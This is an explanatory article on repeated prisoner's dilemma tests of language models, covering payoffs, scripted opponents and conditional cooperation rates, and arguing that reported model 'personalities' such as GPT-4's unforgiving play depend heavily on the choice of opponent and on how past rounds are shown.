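# How the choice of opponent and the display of past rounds affect repeated-game tests of language models

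## What does a repeated-game test of a language model consist of?

In a repeated-game test, a language model plays the same simple game many times against one opponent while a researcher records its moves. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The method comes from behavioural economics, where experimenters have long used such games to measure how people cooperate and how they react when someone lets them down. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) proposed using it on language models because these systems will interact repeatedly with people and with each other. The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma.

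### The prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession, so the repeated version is as old as the game. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which two arrested partners sit in separate cells and each must decide whether to confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate).

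Most experiments replace the prison terms with points. In each cell of the table, the first number is your points and the second is the other player's.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two of you play once. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns you 5 points instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns you 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better in both cases, and the same is true for the other player, so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium because either player could defect and get 5 points instead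 of 3.

The argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs, and researchers choose different numbers. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used the payoffs above for their baseline experiment. Akata and colleagues gave each player 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 0. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, but two players who always defect earn a third of what two players who always cooperate earn under the first set of payoffs, and five eighths under the second.

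### Known and unknown endings

In a repeated game, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. If one player defects in round 4, the other can defect in round 5, and that prospect may be enough reason to cooperate. Whether it is depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

When both players know that a repeated prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds, they both defect in round 10 because nothing follows it. Neither can then influence round 10 by cooperating in round 9, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning runs back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it leaves permanent defection as the only equilibrium that still holds after every possible sequence of earlier moves. It requires each player to be certain that the other reasons in the same way and will go on doing so even after several rounds of cooperation. In practice,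 according to the encyclopedia, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds.

Pal and colleagues ran ten-round games among Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 and 2025, and told the models that each game would last exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in round 10 of every game and never earlier, while the other four models cooperated throughout. Their cooperation in the last round is odd, because defecting in a known last round gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so a player doesn't need to reason about the opponent to choose it.

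The alternative is a random end. After each round the game continues with some probability *p* and otherwise stops. No round is ever known to be the last, so backward induction has nowhere to start. Cooperation can then pay even for a selfish player, and a short calculation shows when. Suppose your opponent cooperates until you defect once and then defects for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you earn 3 points in each of an expected 1/(1 − *p*) rounds. If you defect now, you earn 5 points once and then 1 point in each of an expected *p*/(1 − *p*) further rounds. Cooperation does at least as well when

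3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/2. With these payoffs, then, a game that lasts two rounds on average is already long enough for the threat to work. (Pal and colleagues state the horizon the other way round, as a probability *w* that the game stops, so that *w* = 1 − *p*.)

Defecting ten times in a row is therefore the textbook solution when the prompt announces ten rounds, but it forfeits points against this opponent when the game has a nine-in-ten chance of continuing after each round.

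### Scripted opponents and the cooperation rate

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability of each move, for every possible history. Each round can end in four ways, so a player in a ten-round game could face any of 349,525 histories, counting the empty one before round 1. A single game passes through only ten of them, so an experimenter has to infer the strategy from ten moves.

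The simplest opponent to arrange is a scripted one, which follows a rule fixed in code. These are the rules that matter most for tests of language models:

| Strategy | Round 1 | Every later round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Random | Either move, with equal probability | Either move, with equal probability |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Copy the other player's last move |
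| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for the rest of the game |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Repeat the last move after earning 3 or 5 points; switch after earning 0 or 1 |
| Defect-once | Defect | Cooperate |

All but the last appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Akata and colleagues added the defect-once opponent to test whether a model would resume cooperating with a player that had defected only once. Under these payoffs, a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different moves, so it keeps exploiting an opponent that never retaliates.

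Most of these rules predate language models. Tit-for-tat won the tournament of computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) draws on a similar list of strategies because they accounted for more than three quarters of the play observed in earlier experiments with people.

Studies usually summarize a game by its cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the tested player cooperates. Some report the defection rate instead, which is the share of rounds in which the player defects. Because a model's replies can vary from one run to the next, experimenters usually play the same match many times and average the results. Fontana and colleagues played 100 games of 100 rounds for each pairing. The cooperation rate doesn't show the order of the moves, so a player that cooperates for five rounds and then defects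 for five gets the same 50% as one that alternates.

### One round, as a program runs it

Unlike a human player, a language model in these experiments keeps no memory between calls. For each move, the experimenter's program sends the model one block of text, the prompt, and the model returns a continuation. Round 1 can influence the model's move in round 7 only if the prompt for round 7 includes information about round 1. The program therefore keeps a record of past rounds and rewrites the prompt before every move.

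Suppose two rounds are over and the third is about to begin. The program joins three pieces of text: the rules, the record of past rounds and a question. The result might look like this, with option A standing for cooperation and option B for defection:

> You are playing a ten-round game with another player. In every round, each of you picks A or B without seeing the other's pick. If you both pick A, you get 3 points each. If you both pick B, you get 1 point each. If your picks differ, the one who picked A gets 0 points and the one who picked B gets 5. Round 1: you picked A and the other player picked B. You got 0 points and the other player got 5. Round 2: you picked B and the other player picked A. You got 5 points and the other player got 0. It is now round 3. Reply with a single letter, A or B.

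Tests commonly label the moves with neutral letters because words such as "cooperate" might influence the model's answer. Akata and colleagues used F and J, and Pal and colleagues used L and R. Other tests name the game and its moves, as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does in its standard prompt.

The program sends this text to the model and reads one move from the reply, but studies differ in how they do this. Akata and colleagues asked for a single token (a word or a fragment of one) and set the model to always give its most probable answer. Ye and colleagues allowed a little randomness. If a reply contained no recognisable move, they asked once more. If the second reply had none either, their program entered a defection as the model's move, so a model that garbles its answers would appear less cooperative than it is.

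Next the program needs the opponent's move. The experimenter must decide who supplies it, which is the first of two choices that greatly affect the test. If the opponent is scripted, a line of code is enough. Tit-for-tat, for example, would return B because the model picked B in round 2. If the opponent is a language model, the program sends it a prompt written from that player's side, with "you" and "the other player" exchanged. This second player may be another instance of the same model (self-play) or a different model (cross-play). With either kind of opponent, the program must settle both moves before it reveals either, because under the rules neither player sees the other's pick before choosing.

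Once it has both moves, the program looks up the points, adds round 3 to its record and builds the prompt for round 4. The other choice is how this prompt presents the past rounds. The example uses one sentence per round, but the program could also print a table, add running totals, or show only the most recent rounds. Each version can come from the same record, but the model receives only the one that the program prints.

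Experimenters also choose features such as the payoffs, the labels and the announced length, which normally stay the same throughout the game. The opponent's moves and the display of past rounds are the parts of the prompt that change as the game goes on, and they affect each other. A different reply from the model in round 3 can draw a different move from the opponent in round 4, which changes the record the model reads in round 5. A small early difference may therefore grow or die out. Ye and colleagues, who varied both the opponent and the form of the history, borrowed the phrase "butterfly effect" to describe this.

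### From moves to character

Repeated-game results attract attention because researchers take a model's moves as evidence of something more lasting than its score in a ten-round game. Fontana and colleagues present such games as a way to evaluate the "norms and values" of models, reasoning that a system built from human writing may reflect human social norms. They read the cooperative play of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as a sign of favourable alignment with positive values. Akata and colleagues called GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, "particularly unforgiving and selfish" after it kept defecting against the defect-once opponent. The vocabulary encourages such interpretations. Axelrod's work on his tournaments made "nice" and "forgiving" ordinary terms for strategies, but they sound like judgments of personality when applied to a product that talks.

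Inferring a model's character from its moves is open to confounds, which are features of the set-up that affect the result and are mistaken for properties of the model. For example, a report might state that "model X is forgiving" based on a test with one opponent, the defect-once script, and one display, a prompt that shows only the three most recent rounds. In that test, model X cooperated in round 1, defected in rounds 2, 3 and 4, and then cooperated through round 10, for a cooperation rate of 70%. It appears to retaliate briefly and then forgive.

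Suppose that model X in fact follows grim trigger, the least forgiving rule in the table, and applies it to whatever the prompt contains. The opponent's only defection, in round 1, appears in the prompts for rounds 2, 3 and 4, so model X defects in those rounds. It cooperates again from round 5, when the prompt no longer shows the defection. If the prompt showed the full history, model X would defect from round 2 to the end, for a cooperation rate of 10%. With the short display, its rate would also be 10% against an opponent that always defects, and 100% against one that always cooperates. Model X follows the same rule in all four games but appears forgiving only in the first.

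## Why can one fixed strategy look cooperative against one opponent and hostile against another?

A strategy fixes what a player does after each history, but the opponent's moves help determine which histories occur. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 90% of the time against the defect-once opponent and 10% of the time against one that always defects. A researcher who reports either figure as the player's cooperativeness is partly describing the opponent.

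### Four rates instead of one

A player that looks back only one round can see four outcomes, written with the player's own move first: CC if both cooperated, CD if the player cooperated and the opponent defected, DC if the player defected and the opponent cooperated, and DD if both defected. Apart from the opening move, the player's strategy consists of four conditional cooperation rates, which are how often the player cooperates after each outcome.

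| Strategy | Round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in how often they cooperate after DC, a round in which the player defected and the opponent cooperated. Tit-for-tat then returns to cooperating, while grim trigger keeps defecting. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in how often they cooperate after DD, a round in which both players defected. A test can't distinguish the strategies in either pair if it never produces the outcome after which they differ.

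### How the opponent sets the weights

In any round after the first, the player cooperates at the rate that belongs to the outcome just past. If a fifth of the earlier rounds ended in CD, the rate after CD governs a fifth of the player's later moves. Call the four rates *r*₁ to *r*₄, in the order of the table, and let *f*₁ to *f*₄ be the shares of rounds that ended in CC, CD, DC and DD. Then

cooperation rate = *f*₁*r*₁ + *f*₂*r*₂ + *f*₃*r*₃ + *f*₄*r*₄.

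In a ten-round game, the shares cover rounds 1 to 9, and the formula gives the expected cooperation rate for rounds 2 to 10. The opening move has to be added separately, but in a very long game it hardly affects the overall rate. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proves the long-run version of the formula for any opponent, including one that remembers the entire game.

The tested player's strategy sets only the *r*s, while the *f*s depend on both players. The opponent has its own four cooperation rates, *s*₁ to *s*₄, defined from its own side. CD for the tested player is DC for the opponent, so after CD the opponent cooperates at rate *s*₃. The players choose at the same time, so the probabilities of their choices multiply. Each row below gives the probability of each outcome in the next round, given the outcome of the current one.

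| From | To CC | To CD | To DC | To DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | *r*₁*s*₁ | *r*₁(1 − *s*₁) | (1 − *r*₁)*s*₁ | (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *s*₁) |
| CD | *r*₂*s*₃ | *r*₂(1 − *s*₃) | (1 − *r*₂)*s*₃ | (1 − *r*₂)(1 − *s*₃) |
| DC | *r*₃*s*₂ | *r*₃(1 − *s*₂) | (1 − *r*₃)*s*₂ | (1 − *r*₃)(1 − *s*₂) |
| DD | *r*₄*s*₄ | *r*₄(1 − *s*₄) | (1 − *r*₄)*s*₄ | (1 − *r*₄)(1 − *s*₄) |

This is the transition matrix, *M*. Multiplying the probabilities for round 1 by *M* gives those for round 2, and so on. Over a long game, the average shares settle on a distribution that *M* leaves unchanged, *f* = *fM*. For example, when win-stay, lose-shift plays a coin-flipper, whose four cooperation rates are all 1/2, CC and DD are each followed by CC or CD with equal probability, while CD and DC are each followed by DC or DD with equal probability. The only distribution that *M* leaves unchanged gives each outcome a share of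 one quarter. Win-stay, lose-shift always cooperates after CC and DD and never after CD and DC, so its long-run cooperation rate is (100% + 0% + 0% + 100%)/4, or 50%.

When all eight rates lie strictly between 0 and 1, there is only one such distribution, and the opening moves stop mattering. When some rates are exactly 0 or 1, the opening moves can matter forever. Akin gives the example of two tit-for-tat players. If both open with the same move, they repeat it forever. If only one opens with defection, they swap moves every round, so each cooperates half the time.

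The appendix to *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) lists the one equation that each rule of this kind guarantees about the long-run shares of outcomes. With the player's move listed first, tit-for-tat makes CD as common as DC; win-stay, lose-shift makes CD as common as DD; and grim trigger makes the share of CD zero. Everything else depends on the opponent. The player's cooperation rate is the share of CC plus the share of CD, and the opponent's is the share of CC plus the share of DC. Since tit-for-tat makes CD and DC equally common, a tit-for-tat player's long-run cooperation rate equals its opponent's.

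The matrix assumes that both players look back one round. For the opponent, this is less restrictive than it seems, because a one-round player scores the same against an opponent with a longer memory as it would against some opponent with a one-round memory. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved this in 2012, and *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) restates it. The assumption does restrict the tested player. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) points out that a player that looks back two rounds needs sixteen rates. Four rates therefore only approximate such a player, and some language models do look back that far. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to Claude Sonnet 4, it defected after mutual cooperation if the opponent had exploited it in the round before that.

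### Ten rounds worked by hand

Here are the moves of three strategies against the defect-once opponent.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect-once opponent | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

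In round 2, tit-for-tat copies the opponent's one defection, and it then copies cooperation to the end, so nine of its ten moves are cooperative. Rounds 1 to 9 contain one CD, one DC and seven CCs, so the formula gives a cooperation rate for rounds 2 to 10 of (1 × 0% + 1 × 100% + 7 × 100%)/9, or eight moves in nine. The cooperative opening move makes it nine in ten. Win-stay, lose-shift earns 0 points in round 1, so it switches to defection. It earns 5 in round 2, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting and earns 5 in every remaining round.

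Against an opponent that always defects, the same player alternates between cooperation and defection. It cooperates in round 1, earns 0, and switches to defection. Mutual defection earns it 1, which also counts as a loss, so it switches back to cooperation. It cooperates in five of the ten rounds, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger cooperate once and then defect nine times.

The coin-flipper calls for probabilities. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then with probability 1/2 in each of nine rounds, which gives 5.5 expected cooperative moves. Win-stay, lose-shift gives the same number, because its move and the opponent's match half the time. Grim trigger cooperates in a given round only if every earlier flip came up "cooperate", so the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512, just under 2. (A longer game barely raises that sum. Over 100 rounds the same pair would produce a cooperation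 rate of about 2%, so the length of the game is part of the measurement too.)

| Tested strategy | Always cooperates | Copy of itself | Always defects | Defect-once | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 100% | 10% | 90% | 55% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 55% |

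Each player in this table follows the same rule in every column, yet three of the four rows range from 100% down to 10%.

### Outcomes that never occur

The first two columns don't distinguish the strategies. When neither player is ever the first to defect, every round ends in CC, as Glynatsi and colleagues observe of the strategies that Axelrod called nice. The weight on CC is then 1 and the other three weights are 0, so the rates after CD, DC and DD drop out of the formula. Of the sixteen deterministic rules that depend only on the previous round, eight cooperate after CC, and any of those eight scores 100% in self-play if it opens with cooperation. They include always cooperate, which never retaliates, and grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection.

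Language models run into this problem in practice. Pal and colleagues asked each of their five models for a move fifty times in round 1 and fifty times after each outcome of a single previous round, with these cooperation rates:

| Model | Round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
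| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

GPT-4o's row is grim trigger exactly. Claude Sonnet 4 retaliates after being exploited but makes peace after any other outcome. When the same researchers had the models play each other and themselves, telling them that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round of all fifteen pairings. An observer of those games would have concluded that the five models were alike. Put into the formula, the rates in the table predict that over ten rounds against a constant defector GPT-4o would cooperate 10% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33%, Llama 3.3 70B 47%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 50%. (Those predictions hold for prompts that describe only the previous round, as the prompts behind the table did.)

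An experimenter learns more from the defect-once opponent than from self-play, since it forces at least one decision about whether to retaliate. But it can't separate grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift, because both rules make identical moves against it and cooperate in 10% of rounds. The two rules differ only after mutual defection (DD), which never occurs in that game because the opponent has switched permanently to cooperation by the time the tested player defects. GPT-4's refusal to resume cooperating with this opponent therefore fits either rule. A constant defector does produce DD, and against it grim trigger cooperates in 10% of rounds and win-stay, lose-shift in 50%. But it never produces DC, where the tested player defects and the opponent cooperates, so it can't separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger. An experimenter who uses both opponents can tell all three rules apart.

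Some researchers record only how often a model cooperates after the opponent cooperated and after the opponent defected, ignoring the model's own previous move. This halves the number of rates, but the remaining two can change with the opponent even when the strategy doesn't. In the ten-round games above, the win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates after four of the constant defector's first nine defections, but not after the defect-once opponent's only defection. The same strategy would therefore get a "forgiveness" score of 44% in one test and 0% in the other.

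*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used this pair of rates to sort 25 models into types. It classed a model as a "grudge-holder" if the model cooperated more than 60% of the time after the opponent cooperated and less than 3% of the time after the opponent defected. Gemini 3 Flash got that label, with rates of 83.6% and 0.3%, and the paper compared its pattern to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat would get the same label, since it scores 100% and 0%, and it retaliates only for as long as the opponent defects. The rates show that Gemini 3 Flash nearly always answered a defection with a defection, but not how long it kept defecting after the opponent returned to cooperation.

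### What an average over opponents measures

Averaging over several opponents does not remove these differences, because either rule can come out as more cooperative depending on which opponents are included. Against the constant defector and the coin-flipper, win-stay, lose-shift averages 52.5% cooperation and tit-for-tat 32.5%. Against the constant cooperator and the defect-once opponent, tit-for-tat averages 95% and win-stay, lose-shift 55%.

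Axelrod's tournaments are the older precedent. He had computer programs play the repeated game against one another and compared their total points rather than their cooperation rates. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament and then a second one. It cannot finish ahead of its opponent in any single match, because it defects only in the round after the opponent has defected and so never exploits an opponent more often than the opponent exploits it. It won because it scored well with many of the other programs, so its total depended on which programs entered.

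Replacing one strategy in a tournament can change which one wins. Suppose tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect play ten rounds against each other and against copies of themselves, with the payoffs used above. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger earn 69 points each, and always defect earns 38. If always cooperate replaces grim trigger, tit-for-tat still earns 69, but always defect wins with 74 because it earns 50 points against always cooperate.

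Later work confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments because earlier results typically rested on a few somewhat arbitrarily chosen opponents. They found no single strategy that does well across diverse conditions. Tit-for-tat's two tournament wins are therefore evidence of how it performs against those entrants, though the 2024 finding doesn't make it a poor strategy.

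The same thing can happen with language models. Pal and colleagues also computed tournaments between the strategies they had inferred for their five models. In one of them, where mutual cooperation paid 10 points and mutual defection 5, Claude Sonnet 4 came first, GPT-5 second, Llama 3.3 70B third and GPT-4o fourth. These four earned exactly 10 points a round against each other and against themselves, so they would have tied without the fifth entrant, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their order came entirely from their games against Gemini, which defected in the first round a fifth of the time.

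Affonso's headline comparison is a larger example. Across ten cooperation games, four of them prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time. He considered the gap between Anthropic's budget and frontier models consistent with cooperation rising with a model's capacity. But Haiku played fifteen other models, a copy of itself and the scripted strategies, while Opus played only the scripted strategies. The other models included GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated 1.5% of the time. The opponent had just defected in about 50% of Haiku's recorded cases and 28% of Opus's.

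The published counts allow a rough correction for differences in opponents' moves. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, compared with 68.5% and 5.1% for Haiku. Weighted by how often each model's opponents cooperated or defected, these rates give overall cooperation of 68% for Opus and 37% for Haiku after the first round, a gap of about 31 points. The gap would be 12 points if both models had faced Haiku's mix of opponents' moves, and 17 if both had faced Opus's. Opus still looks more cooperative, chiefly because it responds to cooperation with cooperation more reliably, but about half of the gap or more is associated with the mix of opponents' moves. The correction is rough because each model's own moves partly determine that mix. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates more with a player that cooperates more. The two rates might also change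 with different opponents, as the win-stay, lose-shift example showed.

### Is the opponent's influence a confound or the finding?

An obvious objection is that reciprocity means responding to the other player, so a cooperation rate that changes with the opponent is what a test of reciprocity is designed to detect. On this view, calling the opponent a confound treats that result as an error.

Tit-for-tat's cooperation rates of 100, 100, 10, 90 and 55 percent against different opponents are far more informative than their mean of 71. An experimenter who tried to remove this variation would discard the evidence that the player responds to its opponent at all. The frontier Claude models in Affonso's study cooperated fully with a constant cooperator and much less with a constant defector. That difference reflects how the models play and is not a flaw in the test.

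But the reply doesn't justify claims that leave out the opponent. Affonso treats cooperation rates as part of a model's "strategic personality", by which he means the "dispositions that a language model brings to strategic interactions". Such dispositions must exist before the opponent does anything. The four conditional rates could qualify, but the overall cooperation rate can't, because it is a weighted average of those rates and the weights depend partly on the opponent. The finding that Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of rounds against these scripted opponents therefore doesn't show that it is "a 71.5% cooperator", since a different set of opponents could change the rate without any change in the model.

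Whether a model counts as uncooperative in these games sometimes doesn't depend much on its opponent. A model's cooperation rate after round 1 is a weighted average of its rate after the opponent cooperates and its rate after the opponent defects, so it must fall within the range of those two rates. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after cooperation and 1.0% after defection, so as long as those rates hold, no mix of opponents' moves could raise its overall rate after round 1 above 2.1%. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.6's rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 92.8%. The opponent also can't affect a model's opening move, provided that the prompt gives no hint of who the opponent is. Opus 4.6 cooperated in round 1 every time, and GPT-5 Nano did so 2.4% of the time.

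## Was GPT-4 really unforgiving?

GPT-4's reputation as an unforgiving player comes mainly from one pairing. Against the defect-once opponent, it cooperated in round 1 and then defected in the next nine rounds, although the opponent cooperated in all nine. In the same experiment, GPT-4 played seven other opponents and never defected against four of them.

The May 2023 preprint by Akata and colleagues covered only GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025 also included Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2 and an experiment with people.

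### The games

The published version tests five models: GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, and the earlier OpenAI models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each played the prisoner's dilemma against all five models, itself included, and against three scripts: a constant defector, a constant cooperator and the defect-once opponent. The prompt described a ten-round game with 8 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 points and the other player got 0.

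Before each round, the program added sentences stating what both players had chosen and won in every earlier round. When the opponent defected only once, that defection therefore stayed in GPT-4's prompt until the end of the game. The researchers also tried several smaller open models but left them out because they picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

A heat map in the article gives each player's defection rate against each opponent. Every rate covers ten moves, so 90% means nine defections. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected against anyone. The other three models did as follows:

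| Opponent | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Always cooperates | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Defect-once | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| text-davinci-003 | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude 2 | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 20% | 90% |

GPT-4's average defection rate is (90 + 0 + 90)/3, or 60%, against the three scripts, and (0 + 0 + 80 + 70 + 0)/5, or 30%, against the five models. A researcher who had used only the scripts would have reported twice as much defection as one who had used only the models.

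The choice of opponents also changes which model looks more cooperative. Text-davinci-003's defection rate averages 47% against the scripts and 46% against the models, so GPT-4 defects more than text-davinci-003 against the scripts and less against the models. The differences are larger against single opponents. GPT-4 defected nine times against the defect-once opponent, where text-davinci-003 defected once, but never against the constant cooperator, where text-davinci-003 defected nine times.

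Text-davinci-003 defected in 90% of rounds against the three players that never defected, but in only 10% to 40% against the five that did. A test with only the defect-once opponent would make it look forgiving, even though it exploited players that never retaliated. Claude 2 defected slightly less than GPT-4 against the defect-once opponent, so it appears a little more forgiving on that test, yet it defected nine times in ten against a player that always cooperated.

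### One rule fits almost the whole row

GPT-4's row looks like grim trigger, which defects in 0% of rounds against the four players that never defected first, and in 90% against both the constant defector and the defect-once opponent. Together, the results against those last two opponents also rule out tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift.

GPT-4's 80% defection rate against text-davinci-003 also fits. With eight defections, GPT-4 could have earned its 83 points in that game only by receiving 8 points once, 0 once, 5 once and 10 seven times. A grim trigger player would get this result if text-davinci-003 cooperated in round 1, defected in rounds 2 and 3 and then cooperated to the end. In that case, GPT-4 would have kept defecting for the last seven rounds while text-davinci-003 cooperated.

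The game against Claude 2 is the exception. GPT-4 defected seven times and scored 43 points, which is only possible with one round at 8 points, seven at 5 and two at 0. Because it got 0 twice, GPT-4 must have cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had already defected, which grim trigger never does. The heat map also includes a game with the seats exchanged, in which Claude 2 scored 68 points with nine defections. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 got 0 three times in that game and defected only six times. Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 "permanently shifts to defection after a single negative interaction". That is true of the defect-once game, but against Claude 2 GPT-4 shifted only after two or three rounds in which it scored 0.

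Their description of GPT-4 as selfish fits the numbers less well. They attribute its good scores to mostly defecting, especially after the other player has defected once. But GPT-4 cooperated in 47 of the 80 rounds in its row. It earned 581 points in those eight games, third among the eight players, behind Claude 2 with 631 and the constant defector with 640. A player interested only in its own score would have taken more from the constant cooperator, against whom Claude 2 earned 98 points and GPT-4 earned 80. It would at least have defected in round 10, when the other player could no longer respond, but GPT-4 didn't in any game where both players had cooperated until then.

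### Forgiveness or free points?

Another difficulty is that the defect-once opponent never retaliates, so once it has started cooperating, a player can defect against it without losing anything. GPT-4 earned 90 points in that game and would have earned 72 by cooperating in every round. The opponent would then have earned 82 points instead of 10, a much larger gain than GPT-4's loss, but the game doesn't require a player to care about that. GPT-4's nine defections in a row could therefore come from a refusal to forgive or from a preference for 10 points a round over 8.

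Suppose instead that the opponent defects in round 1 and then plays tit-for-tat, copying GPT-4's previous move. A grim trigger player would get 0 in round 1, 10 in round 2 and 5 in each of the other eight rounds, for a total of 50. A player that kept cooperating would get 72. Forgiving therefore scores 22 points more against this opponent, though it scores 18 points less against the defect-once opponent. If GPT-4 had kept defecting against this second opponent, the description "unforgiving" would have been much better supported.

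To check whether GPT-4 had failed to understand that the opponent was willing to cooperate again, the researchers told it outright that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. With this information, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, starting before the opponent had done anything to forgive. This strategy yields 95 points, the most anyone can earn against that script.

But the pursuit of points alone can't explain the rest of the row, because GPT-4 could have gained the same extra points without being punished by defecting against the constant cooperator. It still cooperated in round 10 of that game, when the prompt listed nine rounds of uninterrupted cooperation. The opponent's first defection evidently made the difference, as grim trigger would predict. However, the one game against the defect-once script doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have kept defecting if that had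 lowered its score.

### What the robustness checks cover

Akata and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt had caused GPT-4's reluctance to forgive. They shuffled the order of the options, replaced F and J with other letters, and paid the players in dollars or coins instead of points. They also wrapped the game in two cover stories, gave GPT-4 explicit goals, lengthened the game, and described the numerical payoffs in words. They concluded that the reluctance didn't come from any particular feature of the prompt, and that patterns like this one "reflect broader patterns of LLM behaviour".

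This is a fair amount of evidence, since a quirk of the letter J, for example, probably wouldn't survive so many changes. But the results weren't entirely uniform. Both players cooperated in at most a tenth of rounds in every combination of labels and units except two that used coins. The defect-once opponent defects in round 1, while GPT-4 cooperates, so the joint cooperation rate would be exactly 0 if GPT-4 never cooperated again. GPT-4 must therefore have gone back to cooperating at least some of the time in those two versions.

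How the game ends seems to matter much more. GPT-4 cooperated with every cooperative opponent before a sentence about the ending was added to the prompt. Pal and colleagues, summarizing the supplement to the article, report that it defected in every round once the prompt mentioned a probability that the game would stop, even a very small one. Self-interest doesn't explain this. With these payoffs, cooperating with a grim trigger player earns at least as high a payoff as defecting if the game has at least a 40% chance of continuing after each round, and when the chance of stopping is small, the chance of continuing is well above 40%. A model that defects from round 1 also isn't playing grim trigger.

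The checks mostly kept the same opponent. The variations of labels and units used the defect-once script, so they show how stable GPT-4's reaction is to a player that defects in round 1 and never again. They don't show what GPT-4 would do if the defection came in round 6, after five rounds of mutual cooperation, or if the opponent responded to GPT-4's defections.

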